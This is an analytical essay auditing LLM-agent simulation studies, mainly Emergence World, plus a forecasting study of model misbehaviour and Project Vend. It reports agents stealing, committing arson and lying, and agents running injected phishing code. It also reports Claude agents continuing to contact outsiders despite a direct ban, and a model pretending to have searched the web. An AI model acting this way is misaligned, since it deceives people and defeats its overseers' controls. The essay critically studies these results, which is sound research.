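A 2010 experiment on 61 million Facebook users offers a rare chance to compare a simulated society with a real one. On the day of the US midterm elections, researchers showed some users a reminder to vote and others the same reminder with the faces of friends who had already voted.

Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, rebuilt it at Stanford with 20,000 agents. Each agent had a demographic profile from US census data and a position in a real network of Twitter users. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 or one of its two smaller versions. When an agent logged in, it saw up to five posts and could like them, answer them, and follow or unfollow their authors. It then rated its likelihood of voting from 0 to 4.

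After 15 warm-up rounds, the simulation ran through 30 rounds that represented the days before an election. Some agents saw a banner urging them to vote. Others saw the banner along with the number of users who planned to vote and the ID numbers of up to six of those users whom they followed. On election day, each agent decided whether to vote. The researchers repeated the experiment five times. Each repeat included runs in which nobody saw a message, runs in which everyone did, and runs in which a message gradually reached 20%, 40% and then 80% of agents.

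| Effect on turnout | Facebook | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | No detectable effect | No significant effect in 3 of 5 repeats |
| Social message, direct effect | 0.39 points | 3.9 points |
| Social message, indirect effect through other users | 280,000 votes, or about 0.5% of users | 1.7 points |
| Indirect effect divided by direct effect | 4.7 | 0.4 |

The simulation correctly showed that the social message works better than the plain one, but its direct effect was ten times too large. Kwok (2025), *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over*, Stanford's article about the study, describes the simulated indirect effect as much smaller than Facebook's, but this is true only relative to the direct effect. As a share of users, the simulated indirect effect was more than three times as large as Facebook's. The Facebook ratio of 4.7 is itself rough. It comes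 from dividing 280,000 indirect votes by 60,000 direct ones, but 0.39% of 61 million users would be about 238,000 votes, so the percentages and the vote counts don't seem to refer to the same group.

The simulated indirect effect is also uncertain. Shirani and Bayati calculated it by subtracting the 3.9-point direct effect, measured in the gradual runs, from the 5.6-point gain from showing everyone the social message. But half of the agents that received the message in the gradual runs received it only for the last ten rounds. The message's effect on voting intentions grew over time, so part of the remaining 1.7 points may come from longer exposure rather than other agents' influence. The instructions also told agents to engage more with posts that users they followed had engaged with, so some of the social influence was built in.

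The researchers offer several explanations for the differences. Their agents saw the message over 30 days, while Facebook users saw it on one day. Shirani told Kwok that agents focus fully on what they see, whereas people get distracted, and that real relationships are deeper: "if I see my wife vote, that means a lot to me." These explanations are plausible, and further runs could test some of them, for example by showing the message only on election day or adding distracting posts.

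The Facebook experiment is famous, so the model may also have reproduced its results from training data, which Larooij and Törnberg warn language models can do with past events. A fairer test would use the simulation to predict an experiment's results before they are published.

This comparison also shows a limit of the safety factors that Reid and colleagues suggest for simulated failure rates. No single factor would correct both effects in Shirani and Bayati's simulation, because matching the Facebook results would mean dividing the direct effect by ten and the indirect effect by nearly four.

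### The debate about simulated societies

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents represented people. In 22, the main validation was entirely subjective, such as a judgement that the agents seemed believable, and 15 used no other kind. Most of the studies relied on a single run. None included the sensitivity analysis needed to show which assumptions mattered.

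Even comparisons with real data often tested the wrong thing. Researchers studying how a platform's algorithm affects its users checked whether the simulated posts read like real ones, when they should have checked whether simulated users react to one another when and how real users do.

Larooij and Törnberg also doubt that better validation alone would solve the problem. Traditional models could be useful either because researchers had matched them closely to data or because, like Schelling's model of segregation, they were simple enough to explain a pattern. Language-model agents are hard to match to particular people and too complicated to explain a pattern simply.

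Anthis and colleagues published their defence in the same month, so neither paper is a reply to the other. They acknowledge that simulated people can be too uniform, biased or eager to please, can reach humanlike answers in unhumanlike ways, and may fail in unfamiliar settings. They think these problems can be solved and support cautious use in pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

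They also point to two studies. In one, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in treatment effects across 70 experiments, after adjustment for measurement error. In the other, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulated version of each. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did.

These results concern people who respond on their own. Larooij and Törnberg left such studies out of their review because the simulated people don't affect one another. Both sides could be right, because a model may predict individual answers well and still get the spread of influence wrong. One simulation in the review reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, in which early votes on a comment sway later ones, but the effect was stronger than among people.

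Several later papers take a middle position. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) supports using simulations to find patterns and generate hypotheses, but recommends limiting what researchers claim because models tend towards an "average persona". *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that matching human averages is not enough evidence, and calls for audits of how agents interact and what information they receive. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) proposes comparing simulated users with what real users did.

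Ye and colleagues argue that stronger claims need stronger tests. An exploratory result should at least hold up under a change of prompt, random seed or model, while policy advice needs the most thorough testing. They answer the objection that all research methods are sensitive to small choices by saying that other fields have developed ways to check for this. They accept that testing every choice is impractical, and recommend starting with those most likely to affect the claim. These aren't always obvious. In their simulation of a social network with 100 agents, changing how much the agents remembered made no significant difference, but showing them ten posts instead of five strengthened the echo chambers.

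Only part of this debate applies to red teaming. The chair company doesn't have to show that its buyer agent behaves like a human clerk, because the agent it tests is the one it will deploy. The critics' objections do apply to any simulated customers, supervisors or strangers in the test.

### From simulation to monitored deployment

Testers can learn much more from the staged path that Reid and colleagues recommend if they write down a forecast before each stage and compare it with what happens. Williams and colleagues did this for OpenAI's models, though in chat conversations rather than groups of agents. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then counted the same kinds in real use of the newer model. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real rates, but made those for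 earlier models retrospectively.

Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the method look better than it was, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would not change from the previous model did about as well overall. The simulation was more useful where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and did better than that assumption in 8 of 11 such cases.

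The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the live one. Williams and colleagues estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

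For the chair company, the path could look like this:

1. **Simulation.** The testers find the double purchase and add order numbers, which lowers the failure rate from 12% to about 1%.
2. **Isolated copy.** They replay last year's orders with the supplier's recorded stock-check times and the real list of tools. No order leaves the company.
3. **Limited pilot.** The agents place 100 small real orders, and an employee approves each payment. The testers record what the agents tried to do before the employee stepped in.
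4. **Monitored deployment.** The software flags any request with two invoices, and staff and suppliers can report problems that nobody expected.

Even a pilot with no failures couldn't confirm the forecast of 1%, because 100 orders can only rule out a rate above about 3%. The employee's approvals also make the pilot different from full deployment. Reid and colleagues warn that extra supervision can hide coordination problems that appear once it is reduced, so the company should withdraw the approvals gradually and keep counting failures.

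To show that a simulated multi-agent failure predicts a real one, researchers would have to define the failure in a simulation and then count it the same way in real use. *Project Vend* is the nearest documented case. Its chief executive and shopkeeper agents, which ran on the same underlying model, sometimes wrote to each other all night and drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic compares this to a "spiritual bliss attractor state" described in its Claude 4 system card, which reports on the model's testing. A pattern from testing seems to have reappeared in a working shop, but Anthropic drew the comparison afterwards and reports neither a forecast nor a count of such nights.

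The shop also produced problems that a simulation designer would be unlikely to think of. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in *Project Vend*, also makes a simulated vending business for testing agents, and has since opened a café and other real businesses. Each has a lead agent that directs sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics (Fortune, 2026). Counting the same failures in the simulated and real businesses would provide the comparison that *Project Vend* lacks.

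## Auditing a published result: Emergence World

Nobody has a real town of AI agents to compare with a simulated one, so reviewers have to judge a study like Emergence World from its own runs and records. The New York startup Emergence AI, which builds AI agents for businesses, released the study in May 2026. In September it released a follow-up with newer models and planted attacks. The company published the prompts and logs of the May study, so outsiders can check much of it in detail.

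### Ten agents in each of five towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations, including a town hall, a library and a police station. Its weather follows New York's, and the agents can read live news and search the web. They have more than 120 tools and keep diaries and notes on their relationships. They can also propose laws, which pass if 70% of the agents vote for them.

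Each agent starts with three credits. Its energy falls constantly, recharging costs credits, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Agents earn credits when others vote to reward their work, but they can also steal them. The town has tools for stealing, punching and setting fire to buildings, and the tool descriptions label all three acts illegal or criminal.

Emergence AI ran five versions of the town for up to 15 days, each with the same ten roles. Four versions each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth mixed the four models. The crime counts below come from the company's blog post, *Emergence World*, and cover successful punches, thefts and arsons.

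| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead after about four days) | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) | No votes |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Most votes of the five, close to 55% in favour |

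The Gemini and Grok worlds both had about 46 crimes a day. The total for the Gemini world was almost four times as high because that world lasted almost four times as long, so the totals are easy to misread.

The 98% approval rate in the Claude world partly reflects the voting rule. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer had voted for it, so the last three agents often had no chance to vote. Proposals received 5.7 votes on average. The agents that voted rarely disagreed, but the approval rate doesn't show what the slower agents thought.

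### One reported run per world

Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration "several times", and that the numbers varied between runs but the broad behaviour of each world was consistent. All the published figures come from one representative run per world, so they are single-run results even though repeats exist. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, the range of results or how the researchers chose the representative runs, and the released logs cover only those runs.

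The researchers therefore make no statistical claims about model rankings, and ask readers to treat their observations as illustrations, not as causal claims about the models. They also note that they used cheaper models rather than each company's best. But their definition of the crime measure is less cautious, because it treats a high count under identical rules as a sign that the behaviour comes from the model and not from the environment.

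Press coverage mostly left out the cautions. Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, has a headline calling Claude the safest and mentions neither the repeats nor the choice of one run. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* attributes the 683 crimes to ten Gemini agents in one paragraph and apparently to a single agent in the next.

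The company's conclusions went further than those in its paper. In Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, co-founder Satya Nitta says no amount of model-level guardrails will keep such systems predictable over time. He recommends adding a safety layer based on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system cannot take certain actions.

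Five runs can't support a claim about every possible guardrail. If anything, the Claude world counts against it, because its agents had the same criminal tools as agents in the other worlds and never used them. The paper's separate argument, based on theorems about the limits of training and filtering, doesn't depend on the simulation. The study also didn't test the remedy, since no world had a verifier that blocked the criminal tools. The company has a commercial interest here. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) notes that the company sells business services built on the same idea, but adds that its data are public and open to checking.

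### Could chance produce such different towns?

The four single-model worlds ended very differently, but this is weaker evidence that the model matters than it appears. If the model made no difference and every world had an equal chance of ending in any of four ways, four worlds would show at least three different endings 66% of the time (in 168 of 256 possible combinations). All four endings would differ 9% of the time. Such variety would be less common if some endings were more likely than others.

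Akkil and colleagues give the four single-model worlds in Emergence World four different labels, but by the paper's own definitions these worlds had three different endings. The paper labels the Claude world "stable deliberative governance", the Grok world "collapse", the Gemini world "shared hallucination with sustained conflict" and the GPT-5-mini world "dysfunction without governance". The paper's definition of dysfunction requires an intact population, but every GPT-5-mini agent died. That world instead fits the definition of collapse, which is that fewer than half of the agents are still operating before the 15 days are over. The mixed world, with three survivors, also fits that definition.

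The company hasn't published the repeat runs, which are the most important evidence in the study because they could be much stronger than the published results. Suppose the company ran each of the four models three times, and every model's three runs ended the same way. If the model made no difference, each of the eight extra runs would have a one-in-four chance of matching its model's first run. The chance that all eight match would be 1 in 65,536. With two runs per model, it would be 1 in 256.

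A list of every run, with its crimes, survivors and label, would let readers judge how consistent the results were. The number of repeats alone wouldn't be enough, because "consistent" could mean many things. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, and the paper doesn't mention hiding the model's name from the labelers. The categories are also broad, so a Grok world with 50 crimes and another with 400 would both count as collapse if most of the agents died.

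Consistent results across repeated runs still wouldn't give a precise failure rate. If the Claude world had no crimes in any of three runs, the 95% interval for the share of such runs with at least one crime would be 0% to 71%. The runs may also have received different live news. Akkil and colleagues note that testers can switch off the news feed.

### What the town invited its agents to do

A model's crime count also depends on what the agents' instructions encourage. The instructions describe a need called influence, which falls over time. They list punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, followed by a reminder that physical violence is criminal. They list theft alongside earning and spending credits, with a warning that it is illegal and risky. They also call for a "bias toward action".

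Some roles go further. Anchor, the conflict mediator, is told to "manufacture productive conflict" and use physical confrontations. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, is told to take what it can. In the Grok world's first recorded fight, Blackbox punched Anchor, who hit back within the same minute. Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools on purpose, to create moral dilemmas. That is a reasonable way to provoke failures, but few companies would give their agents such tools or instructions, so the crime counts can't predict how often these models would break rules at work.

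An agent named Mira tested whether billboard posts could influence the human operators, and the blog post presents this as showing an awareness that nobody had explicitly programmed. The instructions also weaken this claim, because Mira's role was to run social experiments, set up trust tests and spread strategic information, though extending the experiments to humans was new.

The rules are less complete than the coverage suggests. Akkil and colleagues write that all agents received explicit prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and resource hoarding. The prompts, tool descriptions and constitution they reproduce ban theft, violence and arson, but not deception or hoarding. The text also differed slightly between models, because each agent's instructions named the model it ran on. A rerun could remove that line to check whether the name affects the results.

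### Claude agents in mixed company

The blog post's claim with the widest implications is that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, which Akkil and colleagues call *normative drift*. The claim is based on the two Claude agents in the mixed world. Claude agents committed no crimes on their own but turned to intimidation and theft among other models.

The claim rests on three violations in 8,168 actions. One Claude agent, Kade, committed all three against Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and then stole from her twice. The threat wouldn't count as a crime in the study's main measure, which covers only punches, thefts and arsons. The other Claude agent, Lovely, committed no violations in about 4,000 actions.

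Kade also took more actions in the mixed world (4,122) than in the Claude world (1,826), and so had more opportunities to commit violations. If Kade's violation rate had been the same in both worlds, at 3 per 4,122 actions, there would still have been about a 26% chance of no violations in the Claude world. If the three acts count as one episode, which seems fairer, the chance is 64%. The other nine agents in the Claude world also committed no violations, which strengthens the contrast. But all ten shared one run, so the comparison is between one mixed run with an episode and one Claude run without one.

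Even if the difference is real, it may have nothing to do with norms. Nobody burned down a home in the Claude world, so its agents never faced the provocation that Kade did. Kade may have been retaliating, and might have done the same in the Claude world if an agent there had burned down a home. The run does show that a Claude agent can break the rules after another agent attacks it.

The Grok agents changed much more, committing violations in 4.6% of their actions in the Grok world but only 0.4% (10 of 2,277) in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a surrounding majority of agents with few violations restrained them, but elsewhere they describe the same population as a "high-violation majority". The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the surrounding models from the effect of the agents' roles. Grok agents filled all ten roles in their own world but only three in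 the mixed one, and those three didn't include Anchor or Flora, both involved in the Grok world's early violence. Comparing the same three roles in both worlds would be fairer, and the released logs should make that possible.

Violations in the mixed world were also spread very unevenly among agents on the same model. Flora and Mira, who both ran on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations that the paper counts (91%), while Anchor, the third Gemini agent, committed 3. Anchor took fewer actions, but its violation rate was still only 0.6%, compared with 7.8% for Flora and 3.1% for Mira. Flora and Mira had also declared each other romantic partners, and both turned to arson, so their crimes are hardly independent. Their 91% share may reflect their relationship more than it reflects Gemini. Their roles could have contributed too, since Flora's instructions included destabilising rivals.

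### 237 crimes or 352?

The blog post gives 352 crimes for the mixed world, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The breakdown has columns for thefts, arsons and "violations". The violations column seems to cover only punches and threats, because the paper's total is the sum of all three columns. Reading the violations column as the total would give 158.

Neither document explains the gap of 115. The arson count could account for part of it, since the breakdown lists 28 arsons for Flora and an appendix lists 56. Using the higher number would raise the total to 265, which still leaves 87 crimes unexplained. The blog post's count may also include failed attempts, or the two counts may cover different periods. The company has released the tool-call logs of these runs, so anyone could settle the question by counting the successful punches, thefts and arsons.

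The two documents also differ on why crime in the mixed world levelled off. The paper suggests that the behaviour reached saturation or that the population developed some internal restraint, and it uses the crime curve as its main support for normative drift. According to the blog post, the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. Those deaths alone could have flattened the curve, so a fair test would compare crimes per living agent per day.

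### Checking the deception classifier

Akkil and colleagues looked for lies by having an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions from the five worlds. They then checked every flagged action against the town's records of credits, votes and events.

| World | Flagged as deception | Confirmed | Wrongly flagged | Impossible to check | Declared experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
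| Mixed | 28 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini | 16 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed world were correct. The judge often marked true accusations as lies. In one case, an agent complained that another had stolen five credits and committed arson, and the records showed that the other agent had done both. These errors become more common as real crime increases, because agents have more to complain about. The Claude world had no crimes and no wrong flags. A single correction for all five worlds therefore wouldn't work, and a comparison of raw flags would be biased against the violent worlds.

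The checked results complicate the headline that Claude was the safest, because the Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. Most of these lies were appeals from agents that said they had no credits left when they still had some. The ranking by lies is also weak, because a lie told to five agents counts as five. The 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes.

Checking claims against records has limits too. Akkil and colleagues list a mention of an agent called Lux as confirmed misinformation because Lux never existed. But the town hall had marked the proposal to create Lux as implemented, and several agents spent days preparing a welcome, so whoever mentioned Lux may have believed the official record. The breakdown of confirmed lies by model also doesn't match the reported total of 12, since it lists ten for Gemini agents and three for Grok agents.

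The number of lies the judge missed is unknown. The researchers checked that it caught every punch, theft and arson, but those actions are easy to find because each has its own tool. The judge received only the first 300 characters of an action's details. When a request to the judge failed, the software recorded the whole batch of 50 actions as harmless, which affected up to 200 actions in each of the Claude and Grok worlds. The number of confirmed lies is therefore a minimum. People could estimate the rest by reading a random sample of the actions the judge didn't flag.

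### The case for long runs

Akkil and colleagues compare ordinary agent tests to exams, with a set task, a clean environment and a score within hours. But companies will run agents for weeks or months, and in that time memories build up, alliances form and small biases can grow.

Their own data give this some support. In the Claude world, the judge flagged no actions in the first nine days and 29 after that. Kade's thefts also came on day 10, so a one-week test would have found neither crimes nor suspected lies. In contrast, the Grok agents were fighting within hours and dead within days, and the GPT-5-mini agents didn't last beyond a week. Short runs would have been enough for those two worlds and left money for more repeats.

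The researchers also report that the worlds had diverged within the first week, and suggest that early data could predict how a long run will end. Five worlds are too few to test this, and the early crime rate alone wouldn't have predicted how they ended. The Gemini and Grok worlds had about the same number of crimes per day, but all the Gemini agents survived and all the Grok agents died. A proper test would choose a forecasting rule using some runs and then try it on new ones.

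Belinda Chiera, deputy director of the Industrial AI Research Centre at Adelaide University, told Live Science that long tests can reveal failures that short ones miss. She added that open-ended environments make it harder to isolate causes and compare runs. She recommended using both kinds of test. She sees Emergence World as a way to "stress-test a possibility space", not as a forecast of what agents will do.

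Adrian Kosowski, chief scientific officer of the AI company Pathway, also values long tests because they can show the moment when a small local error changes the behaviour of a whole group. But he warned that "the danger is overinterpreting single runs". He thinks such tests become science only when researchers can reproduce, disturb and explain these moments. Emergence World's saved states and detailed logs would suit this work well, but its May study reports no experiment in which the researchers changed one feature of the town and reran it.

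### Emergence World 2

The September study began its runs on 29 June. It had eight worlds with ten agents each, although Barkley's (2026) Bloomberg report, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, mentions seven worlds. Seven of the eight each used a different model: Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek v4 Pro or Mistral Medium 3.5. The eighth mixed models. Most worlds ran for 16 days, but the mixed one ran for 21 and the Grok world ended on day four.

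This time the researchers injected faults, and every world that lasted long enough received the same ones. Qubit describes three:

- **Phishing, from day 4.** Messages offered free credits and supplied code for the agents to run, at first through a link and later in the message itself.
- **A false memo, on day 10.** It appeared to come from the town hall and warned that human lawmakers were planning to shut down advanced AI, including the town.
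- **Leaked diaries, on day 13.** A search tool let agents read one another's private notes, and the researchers stated openly that the data came from a break-in.

According to Inc. Russia, agents in all seven remaining worlds recognised the phishing and warned the others, but some used the malicious material anyway. Three agents in the Mistral world saved the attackers' code in their notes as useful documentation. The Gemini agents were among the most affected. One used code from the page to raise its own balance and three days later set fire to the bank, believing this would create new money.

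None of the worlds' agents checked the false memo before acting on it. The Gemini agents passed a constitutional amendment within 78 minutes and later voted to dissolve the bank. An agent in the DeepSeek world published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but over the next five days agents there still referred to the shutdown as real more than 500 times. The agent that had published the correction made 56 of those references.

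The responses to the leaked diaries differed between worlds. Nine Gemini agents made 185 searches, but one of them made 140, so the total mostly reflects one agent's behavior. The GPT-5.5 agents made eleven searches, all to find out what had leaked about themselves.

The company ran each world only once, and the authors warn that the results can't show how often any of this would happen, according to Inc. Russia. This is weaker evidence of repetition than the May study's, but the authors describe it more clearly. In all seven worlds, the agents recognised the phishing but didn't fully resist it, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to one model. But the worlds shared the same town, tools and attack wording, and other wording might have produced a different result.

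Attributing later events to the injected faults is harder, because no world ran without them. The attackers' page suggested burning the bank, so a connection is plausible. But by Verdict's count, Gemini agents had committed 111 arsons in the May study without any phishing. The faults also came one after another in the same world, so the agents that read the false memo already had the phishing in their memories.

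The researchers' interventions also changed one of the worlds. The Claude agents decided to contact people outside the simulation, and four replied. The researchers tried to stop the agents with four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban in their instructions. When the researchers finally closed the channel, the agents adopted a "vow of silence" and exchanged about 81% fewer messages. It is useful to know that the agents kept pursuing the plan despite a direct ban, but from the first restriction on, the Claude world no longer had the same configuration as the other seven, so later comparisons with them are unreliable.

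The claim that the agents had invented their own language attracted the most attention. In the Mistral world, the phrase "ledger remembers who" appeared almost 5,000 times and came to mean that past actions would count against an agent. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* presents this as a language meant to shut humans out. According to the Bulgarian report *Нова притеснителна симулация*, Nitta also said there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent than expected.

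The study itself makes more careful claims. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты»*, based on the full report, puts the share of unintelligible messages at 40% for Gemini, 35% for GPT and 30% for Claude. Other language models judged the messages by estimating whether a technically trained observer could work out the general meaning, so the percentages don't measure how many messages people failed to understand. According to the study, shared jargon alone is also not evidence of deliberate concealment.

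The spread of new expressions is easier to believe than the intent to hide. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how conventions form, points out in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026) that researchers have observed the same process in simple models, groups of people and groups of language models. A single-run result deserves more trust when it matches earlier work, and here that work spans twenty years.

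Press coverage again presented events from single runs as general tendencies. Angelo (2026) wrote in Semafor's *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* that agents can "easily" team up to get around restrictions, but one run of each world isn't enough to establish how easily they do so.

### The Grok and GPT worlds across the two studies

Using the same platform does not necessarily make the second study a repeat of the first. The results for the Grok worlds do seem consistent, since the agents died out after about four days in both studies.

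| | May study | September study |
|---|---|---|
| Grok model | Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | Grok 4.3 |
| Grok world | All dead after about four days, 183 crimes | All out of energy, world ended on day four |
| GPT model | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.5 |
| GPT world | All dead within seven days, no votes | Ran for more than two weeks |

This is some evidence that populations of Grok agents have trouble surviving in this town. The injected faults can't explain the September collapse, because the Grok world ended before it had to deal with them. But the two runs used different models, and the rules may have differed too. In September, agents were deleted only after 24 hours at zero energy, whereas in May they were told in their instructions that they would die on reaching zero. The similar timing could also come partly from the town, because agents that fail to earn credits run out of energy on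 a schedule set by their starting supply, whatever model they run on. A run with twice the starting credits would show whether the collapse comes later or not at all.

The GPT worlds had opposite outcomes. The GPT-5-mini agents neglected their own survival, while the GPT-5.5 agents were still active on day 13, when one publicly promised not to search other agents' diaries for secrets. A likely explanation is that GPT-5.5 is newer and more capable, but changed conditions and chance could also have contributed. Anyone who concluded in May that GPT agents can't run a town would have been wrong about the next GPT model tested.

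The mixed-world results also differ between May and September. Gemini agents committed most of the violations in May, while in September, according to Inc. Russia, Grok agents were the most prone to violent or illegal acts. Some models that caused a lot of harm in their own worlds caused almost none in the mixed one, much as the Grok agents had in May. The influence of the surrounding population is therefore worth testing properly, with the same models and roles in single-model and mixed worlds.

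### Which claims hold, and what to rerun

Emergence World supports claims about what is possible, one of the five kinds of claim. Its records show that Gemini agents can burn down buildings despite a ban, that a Claude agent can steal after an attack, that an agent can vote for its own removal, and that agents can recognise phishing and still save the malicious code. These findings are enough to justify removing tools that agents don't need and blocking payments to unknown accounts.

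The claim that the model affects how a town ends is plausible, and the unpublished repeats may already be enough to establish it. If they aren't, the company could run each of the four models from the May study five times. Comparing every pair of models takes six tests, which lowers the usual threshold of 0.05 to about 0.0083 for each. With five runs per model, a perfect split between two models gives a p-value of 0.0079, just below that threshold. The twenty runs would use roughly 125 billion tokens at the September study's average of about 6 billion per world, though the Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds would need to run for only a week.

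The other claims need different runs.

| Claim | Runs that would test it |
|---|---|
| Claude agents learn bad norms from other models | Claude-only towns in which a scripted fire destroys one agent's home, and mixed towns without the arson tool |
| Gemini agents cause most of the crime in a mixed town | Repeats in which the models rotate through the ten roles |
| Other models restrain Grok agents | Grok agents in the same three roles, surrounded either by Grok agents or by other models |
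| Phishing led to the bank fire | Many continuations from a copy of the Gemini world saved on day 3, half with the phishing and half without |
| Agents use jargon to hide from people | Towns in which agents are told that people read their messages, and towns in which they are told that nobody does |

Each of these should treat each town as one observation, no matter how many crimes or messages it contains. None of them would measure how often deployed agents steal or lie.
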